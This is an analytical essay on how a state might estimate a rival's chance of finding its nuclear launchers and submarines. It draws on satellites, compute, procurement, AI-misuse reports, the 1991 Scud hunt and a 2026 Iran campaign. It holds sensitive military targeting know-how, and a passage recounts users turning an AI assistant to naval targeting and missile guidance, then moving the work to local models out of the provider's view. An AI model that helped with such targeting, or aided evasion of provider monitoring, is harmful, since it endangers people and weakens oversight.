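Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar and former missile engineer, has done the most direct work on how much of China's force would survive a first strike. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu infers that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low, because it lived with this uncertainty for decades.

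*Merits of Uncertainty* (Wu 2019), a lecture on the same model, attributes this to Chinese confidence in the taboo against using nuclear weapons, and to leaders who put political control of the weapons ahead of the weapons' survival. The lecture also forecasts that the United States is highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical capacity. All three cases predate China's new silo fields and the use of AI in targeting, so the model is better evidence of what China has tolerated than of what American systems can find today.

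The result of any such model depends heavily on the assumed chance of finding each weapon, which is the main thing in dispute. Wu (2013), in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, criticises a 2006 article by two Americans who thought the United States had a first-strike advantage over China. The article assumed perfect American intelligence, which Wu considers a fatal flaw. That assumption amounts to setting the chance of finding each weapon to 1.

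A newer model avoids the problem by leaving out hidden weapons. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, simulates an American strike on China's silos with submarine-launched missiles. In the simulation, China should not currently expect any silo to survive, and no more than two or three missiles would be left even if it fills its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade. Press's figure of a 96% chance that two Minuteman warheads destroy a Russian silo would leave about 13 of China's 320 new silos. The difference presumably comes from the choice of warhead and from assumptions about how hard the silos are. No comparable public model of China's mobile launchers and submarines has a measured detection probability to use.

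### Near-certainty for one side, a small chance for the other

In 2013 Wu was reasonably confident that the United States could not count on destroying every Chinese weapon. In the later model, Chinese retaliation was far from assured. These findings are compatible because an attack with a 60% chance of complete success would leave the attacker facing a 40% risk of nuclear retaliation, while the defending state could hardly call its deterrent secure.

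China has relied on an attacker never being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. Wu calls this "first strike uncertainty" in *Certainty of Uncertainty* and adds that it must be high enough to deter an attack.

Suppose the searching state would attack only with a 95% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, and the defending state becomes alarmed once that chance reaches 5%. If misses are independent, the attacker needs a *p* of about 0.9995, while the defending state becomes alarmed at about 0.97. Between those values, the defending state has reason to act even though its rival would not attack. A rival that wanted only to limit the damage to itself might attack at an even lower *p*.

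The defending state's response can itself be dangerous. Loss and Johnson expect that some states would give commanders advance authority to launch, or store warheads with the missiles, and that either step would raise the risk of accidental or mistaken use. A crisis would increase this risk because, as Kallenborn notes, neither side would know whether the attacker really had an opportunity, and each might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to strike.

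## Estimating from satellites, chips, contracts and published research

No defending state can measure the detection probability these models need. In peacetime it has to infer one from indicators, which are observable evidence, such as satellite launches or contracts, of a capability it cannot observe. Most indicators show what a searching state owns or wants to buy, which is often weak evidence of how well its targeting works.

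### Satellites

Sensors set an upper limit on what software can find. If a rival's satellites photograph 60% of the launchers in the hours before a strike, even perfect software will find at most 60% of them in those photographs.

The limit is rising for both the United States and China. In 2025 the US Space Force said that China's military could draw on more than 500 satellites with optical, radar or radio sensors. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, also said in 2025 that it had launched more than 200 satellites in about two years. These figures are not comparable, because the Chinese one covers satellites in orbit and the American one covers only recent launches. Neither shows how many of the satellites carry radar, which, unlike optical sensors, works through cloud and at night.

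Resolution can matter more than the number of satellites. A large launcher is about 20 metres long and 3 metres wide. In an image with half-metre pixels, it covers about 240 pixels, which is enough to show its shape. China's Ludi Tance-4, a radar satellite launched in 2023, stays over the same part of the world in a very high orbit, but its reported resolution is about 20 metres. A launcher would fill less than one pixel. Images at that resolution may be good enough to follow an aircraft carrier, but no software could use them to tell a launcher from a lorry.

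The time between passes matters just as much, because crews can find out in advance when many satellites will be overhead. If satellites pass every 29 minutes, as in the North Korean calculation, a crew that starts a 20-minute drive just after one pass will finish before the next and never be photographed on the road. Doubling the number of satellites cuts the gap to about 14 minutes, so every 20-minute drive includes at least one pass. If each pass covers the whole road, the share of these crews' drives that could be photographed rises from zero to 100%.

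A defending state can work out most of this from orbits, which makes satellites the best peacetime indicator. But an estimate based on them can still put a rival's performance too high or too low. The rival may fall far short of the limit its satellites imply because they are busy elsewhere or its software is poor. It may also exceed that limit, because it can buy images and can locate launchers with drones, intercepted radio calls and informers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) found Chinese military requests for systems that would combine images from military, civilian and foreign-owned satellites, and for AI that would enhance weak or degraded sensor signals. Such enhancement means a sensor's published resolution may understate what its owner can get from it.

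### Chips and training compute

Outsiders often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training a model, as a rough guide to the model's capability. When a developer does not publish the figure, the research group Epoch AI estimates it either by counting the operations implied by the model's design and training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Epoch prefers the first method because the second typically needs more assumptions.

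These estimates can be far off even for a closely watched company. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms. An analyst who knew the true compute would still have underestimated these models if they had judged them by what earlier models achieved with the same amount.

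The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because computers too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that training a model to reason added far more capability per operation than the original training did, so combining the two into a single total can make a model look weaker than it is.

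Targeting software needs much less compute than a frontier model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026 by McFaul and Bresnick, who also co-wrote *Wish List*, describes a Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, all sixteen would take about 500 years to reach 10^26 operations, but the laboratory planned to use existing models from DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than train a frontier model. Its research was on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects look to radar and heat sensors. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, which could not be detected by satellite.

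Totals for a whole country are also uncertain. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes large-scale smuggling of AI chips past American export controls. A state can also benefit from someone else's compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters article based on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reports that military researchers had done this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The resulting models are small enough to run locally.

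An estimate of a rival's compute cannot show whether the rival has a good detector. A rival with little compute may still have one, and a rival with a lot may be using that compute for something else. Chinese planners, for example, learn almost nothing about American targeting from estimates of American chips, since the United States obviously has enough of them.

### Contracts and personnel

Contracts are more direct evidence because some of them specify the task. CSET has done the most systematic work on Chinese military AI procurement. In its newest article, from April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. They also describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, analyse flight paths and compare images. They say they cannot assess from the documents how widely the Chinese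 military uses American chips, or make comprehensive claims about its adoption of AI.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, gives much more detail. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the requests using keywords and a language model, translated them by machine and read a large subset themselves. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Many concerned submarines, including requests for AI to recognise underwater targets by sound and improve acoustic detection. On land, the military wanted software to combine data from different sensors and remove background clutter, and one request sought a way to see through people's camouflage.

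The study is good evidence of what the Chinese military wants. It covers no classified documents, and most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the projects produced a workable system. A few requests include performance figures, such as up to 97% accuracy for cameras that identify a face from the side, but these are the buyer's requirements and concern people walking around military bases.

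A request can be evidence of weakness, because a navy that asks companies for better ways to recognise submarines is probably dissatisfied with what it has. A six-month project from 2023 may since have led to a system in daily use or to nothing, and the original document would not show which.

CSET's earlier study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (September 2025), examined who wins the contracts. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, although state-owned organisations remained the largest suppliers. An observer who watched only the traditional arms companies would miss much of the activity.

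The oldest study, by CSET, found 343 AI-related equipment contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020. That count cannot be compared with the 9,000 requests in two years to show that activity grew thirteenfold, because the later figure is for requests rather than equipment contracts, under a definition broad enough to include data labelling.

Other researchers have trouble checking this evidence. The Chinese documents that the *Wish List* draws on are no longer online. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In the version of its report published by BusinessWorld, Reuters said it had seen a dozen such tenders but could not verify all those Jamestown had seen.

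Personnel are harder to follow, and usually reveal less. A US congressional report in November 2026 said that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, several times. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) notes that nobody has disclosed what they discussed. An analyst might reasonably look harder at Zhipu because such visits show a relationship, but they should not change an estimate of detection probability.

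### Published research

Research papers are the only open source that regularly gives test scores, so the choice of test data matters a great deal. In April 2026 Chinese aerospace researchers presented the Air Target Agent System, which uses a language model to analyse satellite images. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, reports that the system breaks a task into steps, chooses an algorithm for each and recovers from failures without human help. The researchers say it cuts analysis time. One of them, Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the team would explore larger-scale, real applications, which presumably means it had not yet done so. Speed and automation are useful to a state searching for launchers, but neither shows how often the system would find one under netting.

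Claims about submarines need even more care. Much of the academic work on recognising vessels by sound uses two public collections, ShipsEar and DeepShip, which contain recordings of ferries, tugs, cargo ships and similar vessels, but no submarines. A program that scores 95% on these recordings can tell noisy ships apart. The crew of a missile submarine on patrol tries to keep it quieter than the surrounding sea, so the score is weak evidence that the program could detect one.

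Some researchers have tested submarine hunts in simulation instead. Press reports in 2025 described a Chinese team, led by Meng Hao of the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, whose AI system left a simulated submarine with about a 5% chance of escape. A figure like this depends heavily on inputs such as how much noise the submarine makes and how close the aircraft are when the hunt begins. If the simulation starts with the submarine's rough location already known, it leaves out the hardest part of finding a missile submarine.

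Published scores usually overstate how well a method would work against a target that is hiding, because researchers publish to win promotions and grants, and journals prefer successes to failures. But militaries have good reason to keep their best results secret, so a state may do better with methods it has not published. A paper is firmer evidence that a state's researchers know how to build a certain kind of system than of how well that system would perform.

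### What an AI company can see

A state that uses a foreign company's AI model shows that company part of its work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target US naval forces. With Claude's help, the user built a program to collect public information and compile it into targeting handbooks. The material included names of US personnel from photograph captions, transponder identifiers of ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite imagery, and a list of websites that exposed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in equipment such as ships' satellite terminals.

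Anthropic banned the account and passed information to government authorities. It is unclear whether Iran used any of the material in an operation, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). The case is strong evidence of intent and shows how much one user can assemble from public sources. But it provides little evidence about how well AI can find hidden nuclear forces, because a submarine on patrol does not broadcast a transponder signal.

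An AI provider sees a user's requests and code, and may see repeated attempts to fix a problem. Occasionally these include evidence of performance that a procurement study could not have found. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and came back within hours of a test launch to work out why it had failed.

The provider can no longer monitor the work when the user moves it to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. One China-based user had Claude help write software for choosing air-defence targets, and at one point changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The user also connected the software to another model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not monitor it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that then ran entirely on local models, so banning the account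 did not affect the finished platform.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee report that the Chinese military has explored running several Chinese models on isolated networks. They also find that much of the use of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy is hard to track. If the US government cannot easily tell which models American companies are running, it will learn very little about those on a closed Chinese military network. A year without reported misuse would therefore be poor evidence that a rival had done nothing.

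This source also favours the United States, because American companies can pass what they see to the US government, while China has no comparable view of Maven.

### Espionage

Only espionage could directly reveal how well the adversary's AI performs. A copy of the trained detector, stolen by a spy or hacker, would be more useful than a test report because the defending state could run it on photographs of its own launchers. The state knows where those launchers are, so it could measure within days how often the detector finds them under their current netting.

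Thefts of this general kind happen. Anthropic describes a hacking group, probably Russian state spies, that stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers spent several days taking it apart and recovered the product's architecture, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Anthropic does not list detection rates among what they recovered. The group was stealing from industry, and a military targeting model on a classified network should be harder to reach.

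Even if a state stole a rival's detector, much of the question would remain open. To test the detector, the state would need images like those from the rival's own satellites. The test would cover only detection, so the state would not learn whether the rival could fuse reports or keep track of a launcher. The rival might also have a better model elsewhere, or might have planted a poor one. If the rival discovered the theft, it could retrain the model in weeks.

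The value of such a secret depends on how long it stays true. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985. Historians generally think his material helped Moscow realise how easily the US Navy could follow Soviet submarines, and later Soviet submarines were much quieter. This information stayed useful for years because it concerned the submarines' own noise, which changed slowly. A copy of a detector would become outdated sooner if its owner kept updating the original.

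### From indicators to a range

Suppose a state with 100 mobile launchers wants to estimate the share that a rival could locate well enough to strike. It divides the task into three stages and gives each a low and a high value. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Main evidence | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors record the launcher in time | Orbits, resolution, the crews' own driving habits | 50% | 90% |
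| Software and analysts identify it | Published scores on easier targets, the effect of bad weather | 30% | 95% |
| The rival keeps track of it until a weapon arrives | Relay satellites, missile flight times | 60% | 90% |

Multiplying the low values gives 9%, and multiplying the high values gives 77%. The three stages are unlikely to all be at the same extreme unless one cause, such as clear weather, affects them all, but the state cannot rule that out. Multiplying the midpoints gives about 33%, but that single figure leaves out nearly all of the state's uncertainty.

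If the rival then launched more radar satellites, the state might raise its first row to between 70% and 95%. The range would become 13% to 81%, slightly higher but no narrower. If the state instead stole the detector, and set the second row at 80% to 90% after testing it, the range would narrow to 24% to 73%. A new contract for image-recognition software would not by itself change any row, but it would be a reason to revisit the estimate sooner.

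These ranges all stay below 100% because the state assumed that the rival's sensors would miss some launchers. The state therefore needs to add a separate probability for a common-mode failure, such as a stolen movement schedule or a sensor that it does not know about. If it chose 5%, it would report a range of 9% to 77% together with a 5% chance that the share is close to 100%. That 5% alone could reach the level that alarmed the defending state in the earlier example, and counting satellites would do little to lower it.

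## What combat reveals about targeting performance

When a searching state goes to war, other states can see its targeting system work against crews who are trying to hide, which they can't see from contracts or research papers. At first, though, they must rely mostly on the searching state's own account of its success, and such accounts have been badly wrong before.

### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds

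In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds (Soviet-designed ballistic missiles), all from mobile launchers and mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 allied sorties against Scud targets. The Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) counts about 1,460 strikes, mainly because many patrols found no launcher and bombed something else. Aircrews reported about 215 of those strikes as attacks on mobile launchers. Most of the others hit fixed launch sites, missile factories, and culverts or overpasses where a launcher might have been hiding.

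Aircrews claimed about 80 kills, none of them confirmed, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. But Iraq probably started the war with only around 30 mobile launchers, and at least 19 survived. The coalition cannot have destroyed more than about 16, and according to the survey it may have destroyed a handful.

Two other pieces of evidence were much more accurate than the claims made in six weeks of combat reports. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 Scud launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases, even though the flash had just shown them roughly where it was. A small US military test before the war had predicted this difficulty. Aircrews searched at night for a real Scud launcher, and even with precise coordinates they found it "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat.

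Commanders had a reason to believe the reports. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week and only 55 in the remaining 36 days, so the daily rate fell from 4.7 to 1.5. Aircraft destroying launchers could explain the drop, but so could crews spending more time hiding. By the last eight days, the crews were firing about as many missiles as in the second week. The survey accepts that the hunt probably slowed the launches. The difference between delaying launchers and destroying them matters a great deal for a nuclear force, because a launcher that fires a day late can still destroy a city.

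Outsiders learned how wrong the claims were only because Iraq lost the war and had to admit UN inspectors. Time magazine reported after the war that Iraq denied losing a single launcher to the coalition, and that the inspectors had no evidence to disprove it. The inspectors also showed that analysts had overestimated the damage bombing did to Iraq's nuclear programme. By the end of the war American planners had listed eight nuclear sites, and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that bombing had destroyed five and damaged two. By October the inspectors had found 21 sites. Even if the agency was right about all eight, it had assessed little more than a third of the known sites.

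### Faster targeting in the 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis published in November (O'Connor 2026), reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 in the first month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives the same totals but says the second took 38 days to reach. If so, they struck an average of about 320 targets a day after the first day.

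AI clearly helped to produce these numbers. According to the Washington Institute, Maven combined hundreds of intelligence sources and ranked the targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said that intelligence about threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These accounts come from people who run the system, and nobody can rerun the campaign without AI to check them. But they fit earlier reports of a fivefold rise in Maven's capacity.

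### How many launchers survived

Israel began publishing estimates of destroyed launchers within a week. *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (Shoval, 2026) reported on 6 March that the Israeli military thought 100 to 200 launchers were left. About two days later, The Jerusalem Post reported that 75% had been destroyed. In JNS's *IAF officials*, Israeli air force officers forecast that Iran's launch capability could fall to 5% within days.

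That did not happen, and another week of intensive bombing barely changed the estimate. On 12 March Israeli officials put the share at about two-thirds, and two Western assessments put it at 60%, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). Later in March one senior Israeli source said the air force had destroyed or neutralised 75% of about 470 launchers, and four days afterwards another put the figure at only around 60%, a difference of about 70 launchers, The Jerusalem Post reported.

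American intelligence was less optimistic. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* a US assessment that roughly half of the launchers were intact. Israeli officials told them that 20–25% were operational. In May, a New York Times article, republished in the Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), said that, according to newer US assessments, Iran still fielded about 70% of its mobile launchers. The Washington Post had reported 75%.

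The table converts these shares into launchers, on the assumption that Iran began with 470.

| Estimate | Share left | Launchers left | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli source, mid-March | 25% | 118 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Another Israeli source, four days later | 40% | 188 | The Jerusalem Post |
| Israeli military, early April | 20–25% | 94–118 | Britzky and colleagues |
| US intelligence, early April | about 50% | 235 | Britzky and colleagues |
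| US intelligence, early May | about 70% | 329 | Oman Observer |

Much of the gap in April probably comes from launchers that were buried but undamaged. Iran keeps many of its launchers in tunnels. Israel left out those stuck behind a collapsed entrance, while the American total may have included them. If that were the only difference, between 117 and 141 launchers would have been stuck underground, at least a quarter of the original force.

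Whether to count a buried launcher as out of action depends on how long it stays buried. The United States had few bunker-busting bombs to spare, so it sealed many tunnel entrances rather than trying to destroy what was inside. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours?* (2026) reported in April that Iranian crews were repairing underground bunkers and silos within hours of a strike. By May, US agencies believed that Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities. Israel's method therefore gave a fair estimate of what Iran could fire that week, but not of what it could fire a month later.

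But burial cannot easily explain the rise from 50% in April to 70% in May. If the April figure already included the buried launchers, digging them out would not have raised it. Iran may have repaired or built launchers in the meantime, American analysts may have revised their estimate, or the May figure, which covers only mobile launchers, may be a percentage of a different total.

The starting total is doubtful. i24NEWS's *Iran has lost nearly 70% of its missile launch capabilities* gives 420 launchers before the war, and The Times of Israel's *IDF* gives 500. After the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israel had said it destroyed 50–60% of an estimated 200 to 250 launchers, which would have left at most 125. To reach 470 by the following February, Iran would have had to build about 345 launchers in eight months. The Times of Israel says launchers are thought to be relatively simple to build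 and that Iran built more after that war, but it seems more likely that the 2025 estimate was also too low.

Outsiders have partly checked Israel's claims for 2025. The Insider's *Penetrating blows* found visual confirmation for only 60 destroyed launchers, and cites another count of 20. Some of the published strikes hit decoys or obsolete equipment. These counts are minimums because Israel did not publish every strike. Iran's admission that more than 50 launch operators died suggests that many of the targets were real. Even 20 is more than anyone could confirm in 1991, so the hunt for launchers has probably improved, though drones and Israeli spies may have contributed as much as AI.

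### Launch rates and later revisions

American officials again pointed to falling launch rates as proof that the strikes were working. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran remains a stubborn foe after absorbing massive US-Israeli attacks* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90%. Independent data from the conflict monitor ACLED also showed a decline, from almost 100 Iranian strikes, including drones, on 1 March to an average of about 30 a day later in the month. But the rate stopped falling and sometimes rose, which led Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center to ask whether Iran lacked launchers or was choosing to save them. Ankit Panda suggested at the time that Iran was firing missiles more slowly to preserve launchers and relying more on drones. The May assessment and the Iraqi precedent both support that reading.

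Since May, estimates of Iran's remaining missiles have also been revised upward. In early April Israeli ministers were told that Iran had only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. In November The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cited a Western official who put the number at 1,700 or more. Production of 50 a month would have added fewer than 400 since April. Even at the pre-war rate, about twice as high, Iran could not have reached 1,700. The April figure must either have left out many missiles, perhaps because they were buried, or have been far too low.

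American analysts are unsure how many missiles Iran still has. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) reports a US estimate of 1,500 to 2,500, which officials called low-confidence. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that confidence in such estimates can be extremely low even with all the classified information. A third country watching through its own satellites is unlikely to do much better than the state that did the bombing.

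### Why 13,000 targets say little about detection

The total number of targets can rise enormously without any change in the probability of detecting a launcher, which is what a defending state wants to know. Most of the 13,000 targets were not launchers. They included air defences, headquarters, factories and ships, many of which stay in one place or are hard to hide.

If a system that found 50% of Iran's 470 launchers improved to find 90%, it would add 188 targets to the list, or about 1.4% of the 13,000 total. Nobody would notice that increase in the total, but the same improvement would be very serious for a nuclear force.

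In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Yet two months earlier US intelligence had assessed that Iran still had most of its mobile launchers. A target list can run out while much of the enemy's force is intact, because it includes only what the searchers have found and can usefully hit. The surviving launchers must have been in places the searchers did not know about or could not reach.

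Only the first of these is a failure of detection, and both seem to have happened. Sources told Britzky and colleagues that Iran's tunnels were a primary reason more launchers had not been destroyed, and that crews had managed to fire and move before the searchers could track them. The Jerusalem Post described a missile team that emerged from a water facility that had been quiet for most of the war and fired at Israel. The searchers had missed that team for almost three weeks and found out only when it launched.

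The launcher counts therefore put very loose limits on the share of launchers the attackers found. If 70% of the mobile launchers survived and Iran had built no new ones, the attackers destroyed 30% and must have found at least that many. They may also have known which tunnels held most of the others, so the share they had located at some point could be far higher. It was probably not close to 100%, since some crews kept firing from places nobody was watching. This evidence doesn't distinguish launchers the software missed from those the sensors never recorded.

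The former officials whom O'Connor interviewed were mostly concerned with whether AI helped win the war, rather than how well it found targets. Steven Feldstein, formerly of the State Department, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) similarly argues that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. They may well be right about the war, but a country can find most of an enemy's launchers and still not achieve its political goals. O'Connor's headline is stronger than the article, in which former officials say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do.

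In the article, Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments, said that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He was talking about civilian deaths, but the same is true of finding launchers. Feldstein warned that because software now combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. Such a common-mode failure could leave a whole class of launchers off the target list or put a whole class of harmless buildings on it.

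The war's worst known error was a false alarm. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, a failure to heed warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so nobody outside it can say how much the software contributed. This single case is also not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

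### From Iranian launchers to Chinese or Russian ones

A Chinese or Russian planner would have to adjust the Iranian result for several differences before using it, some of which would raise the estimate and some of which would lower it.

Control of the air is probably the largest difference between the Iranian campaigns and a war with China or Russia. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), Israel had been attacking Iran's most advanced air defences since 2024, so their collapse in June 2025 took more than a year to bring about. In 2026 Israel reported air superiority over parts of the country within 24 hours. Drones could then watch Iranian roads for long periods, although some airspace stayed dangerous. The United States could not expect such control over China or Russia at the start of a war, and without it would depend much more on satellites. The Iranian result therefore makes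 American targeting look better than it would be against either country.

Time has the same effect, because the campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, whereas a disarming strike has to destroy everything at nearly the same moment. Even if Israel destroyed 60% of the launchers in the first seven days, a steady rate would amount to about 12% of the remaining launchers per day, or half a percent per hour. The rate was not steady, however, because Israel hit many large missile bases and staging areas early and then struggled to find the smaller teams. A surprise attack on a nuclear force that was still at its bases might do much better than this average, so the adjustment should be smaller for a state that keeps most of its launchers in known garrisons.

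Iran's crews also revealed their positions by firing day after day. Each launch gave the searchers a chance to follow the launcher back to its hiding place. A nuclear launcher on patrol would not have fired before a disarming strike, which is another reason the Iranian result overstates how well a state could find nuclear launchers.

The effect of decoys and terrain is harder to judge. Many of the sites struck in Iran are thought to have contained dummies, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes*. The Gulf War survey records that even a person on the ground could not tell Iraq's best decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards. China and Russia can presumably afford decoys at least as good. They also have more land to hide launchers in, as China is almost six times the size of Iran and Russia about ten times. But a launcher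 for an intercontinental missile is larger and heavier than most Iranian ones, and fewer roads and bridges can carry it. Decoys and land area therefore make the Iranian result too high as a guide to China and Russia, while vehicle size makes it too low. The difference between Iranian mountains and Siberian forest could work either way.

Some differences clearly make the estimate too low. The United States saved bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with China or North Korea, and it may also have held back sensors or methods to keep them secret. In a disarming strike it could use nuclear warheads, which can wreck tunnels that ordinary bombs only seal and can destroy a launcher whose position is known only to within a few kilometres. The war also gave American and Israeli developers many images of real launchers that crews were trying to hide, so their software may now be better than the software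 used in March.

The Iranian result probably overstates how many dispersed launchers the United States could destroy in a sudden attack on China or Russia, because it would have less time and would not control the air. This judgement would be wrong if the United States has an important sensor that it did not use over Iran. The result may well understate how many launchers in tunnels the United States could destroy, because the bombs it held back over Iran matter mostly against those. The result provides no information about missile submarines.

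### Chinese and Russian views of the war

Public commentary from China and Russia has focused more on how well Iran's missiles performed than on how well the United States found them. Zhou (2026) draws lessons about devastating asymmetric warfare and the decline of American power at sea. Military observers quoted by Wei (2026) compare China's ageing DF-15B short-range missiles with the Iranian missiles that got through US defences.

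An article from Sichuan's state-run provincial news service, 川观新闻's *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, calls the Iran war the first in which large AI models were used throughout the command system. This describes how widely the United States used AI, and it would be true whether the models found 30% of the launchers or 90%. *What is the Chinese military thinking about the Iran war?* (Singer, 2026) is an American's imagined memo from a senior Chinese military analyst, so it is not evidence of Chinese opinion.

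Konstantin Sivkov of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences said on 5 March that Iran's missile attacks did not seem to be abating, according to Sputnik's *US-Israeli Efforts to Degrade Iran's Missile Might Failed* (2026). Sputnik is a state outlet with an interest in American failure, and ACLED's count of Iranian strikes had fallen by almost half between 1 and 2 March. Sivkov was closer to the truth about the surviving launchers than the Israeli officers who expected to reduce Iran's capability to 5%, but he was guessing only five days into the war.

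The serious Chinese and Russian assessments are presumably classified, and they may draw on better evidence than anyone has published. Iran's missile forces should know roughly where each launcher was on each day, which launchers they lost, and which of the bombed objects were decoys. The United States and Israel lack this information. If Iran shared its records, China or Russia could compare them with satellite images of the strikes and work out how often the attackers had found real launchers in the open, under cover and in tunnels. They might then know more than the Pentagon does about what Maven missed.

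## Testing one's own forces against an imagined searcher

Iran's records would be valuable because they contain ground truth about a force that someone was actually hunting. A state at peace can produce a similar record, without access to its rival's system, by hunting its own forces. It measures the signals its launchers or submarines give off, searches for those forces with the best sensors and software it can build or buy, and checks the results against its own log of where they were.

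### The US Navy's SSBN Security Program

The US Navy has tested its missile submarines (SSBNs) in this way for more than half a century, though not since their first patrol in November 1960. The war plan then called for launching every weapon immediately, so staying hidden for long mattered less. This changed from 1965, according to *SSBN Security* by Rozmus, a founding member of the programme, because the Defense Department had decided that enough weapons must survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's society. An expert panel then tried to judge how vulnerable the submarines were, and concluded that in most areas there was too little data for a reliable estimate.

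In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, proposed a separate programme to fill the gap. The Navy already had experts in hunting submarines, but Foster thought that people who worked on both hunting and hiding might come to favour one at the other's expense, whereas separate teams would compete. A team at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University began work in 1969, and the programme had official status by 1971. Foster's memo appears in *APL's Submarine Security Program*, a 1992 history by Holmboe and Seymour, two of the programme's managers.

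The team's instructions were to study what the laws of physics would allow a searcher to do, rather than what American intelligence had seen the Soviet Union doing, and to pay little regard to cost. It worked through each physical effect that might give a submarine away:

1. Judge whether the effect could plausibly threaten one submarine or the whole force.
2. List what nobody yet knows about it, such as how far the ocean's natural variability limits a listening device.
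3. Measure both the submarine's signal and the background that hides it, in the laboratory and at sea.
4. Use models and full-scale sea tests to decide whether a searcher could exploit the effect.
5. If so, change the submarine's tactics or equipment.
6. Return to old ideas as technology improves.

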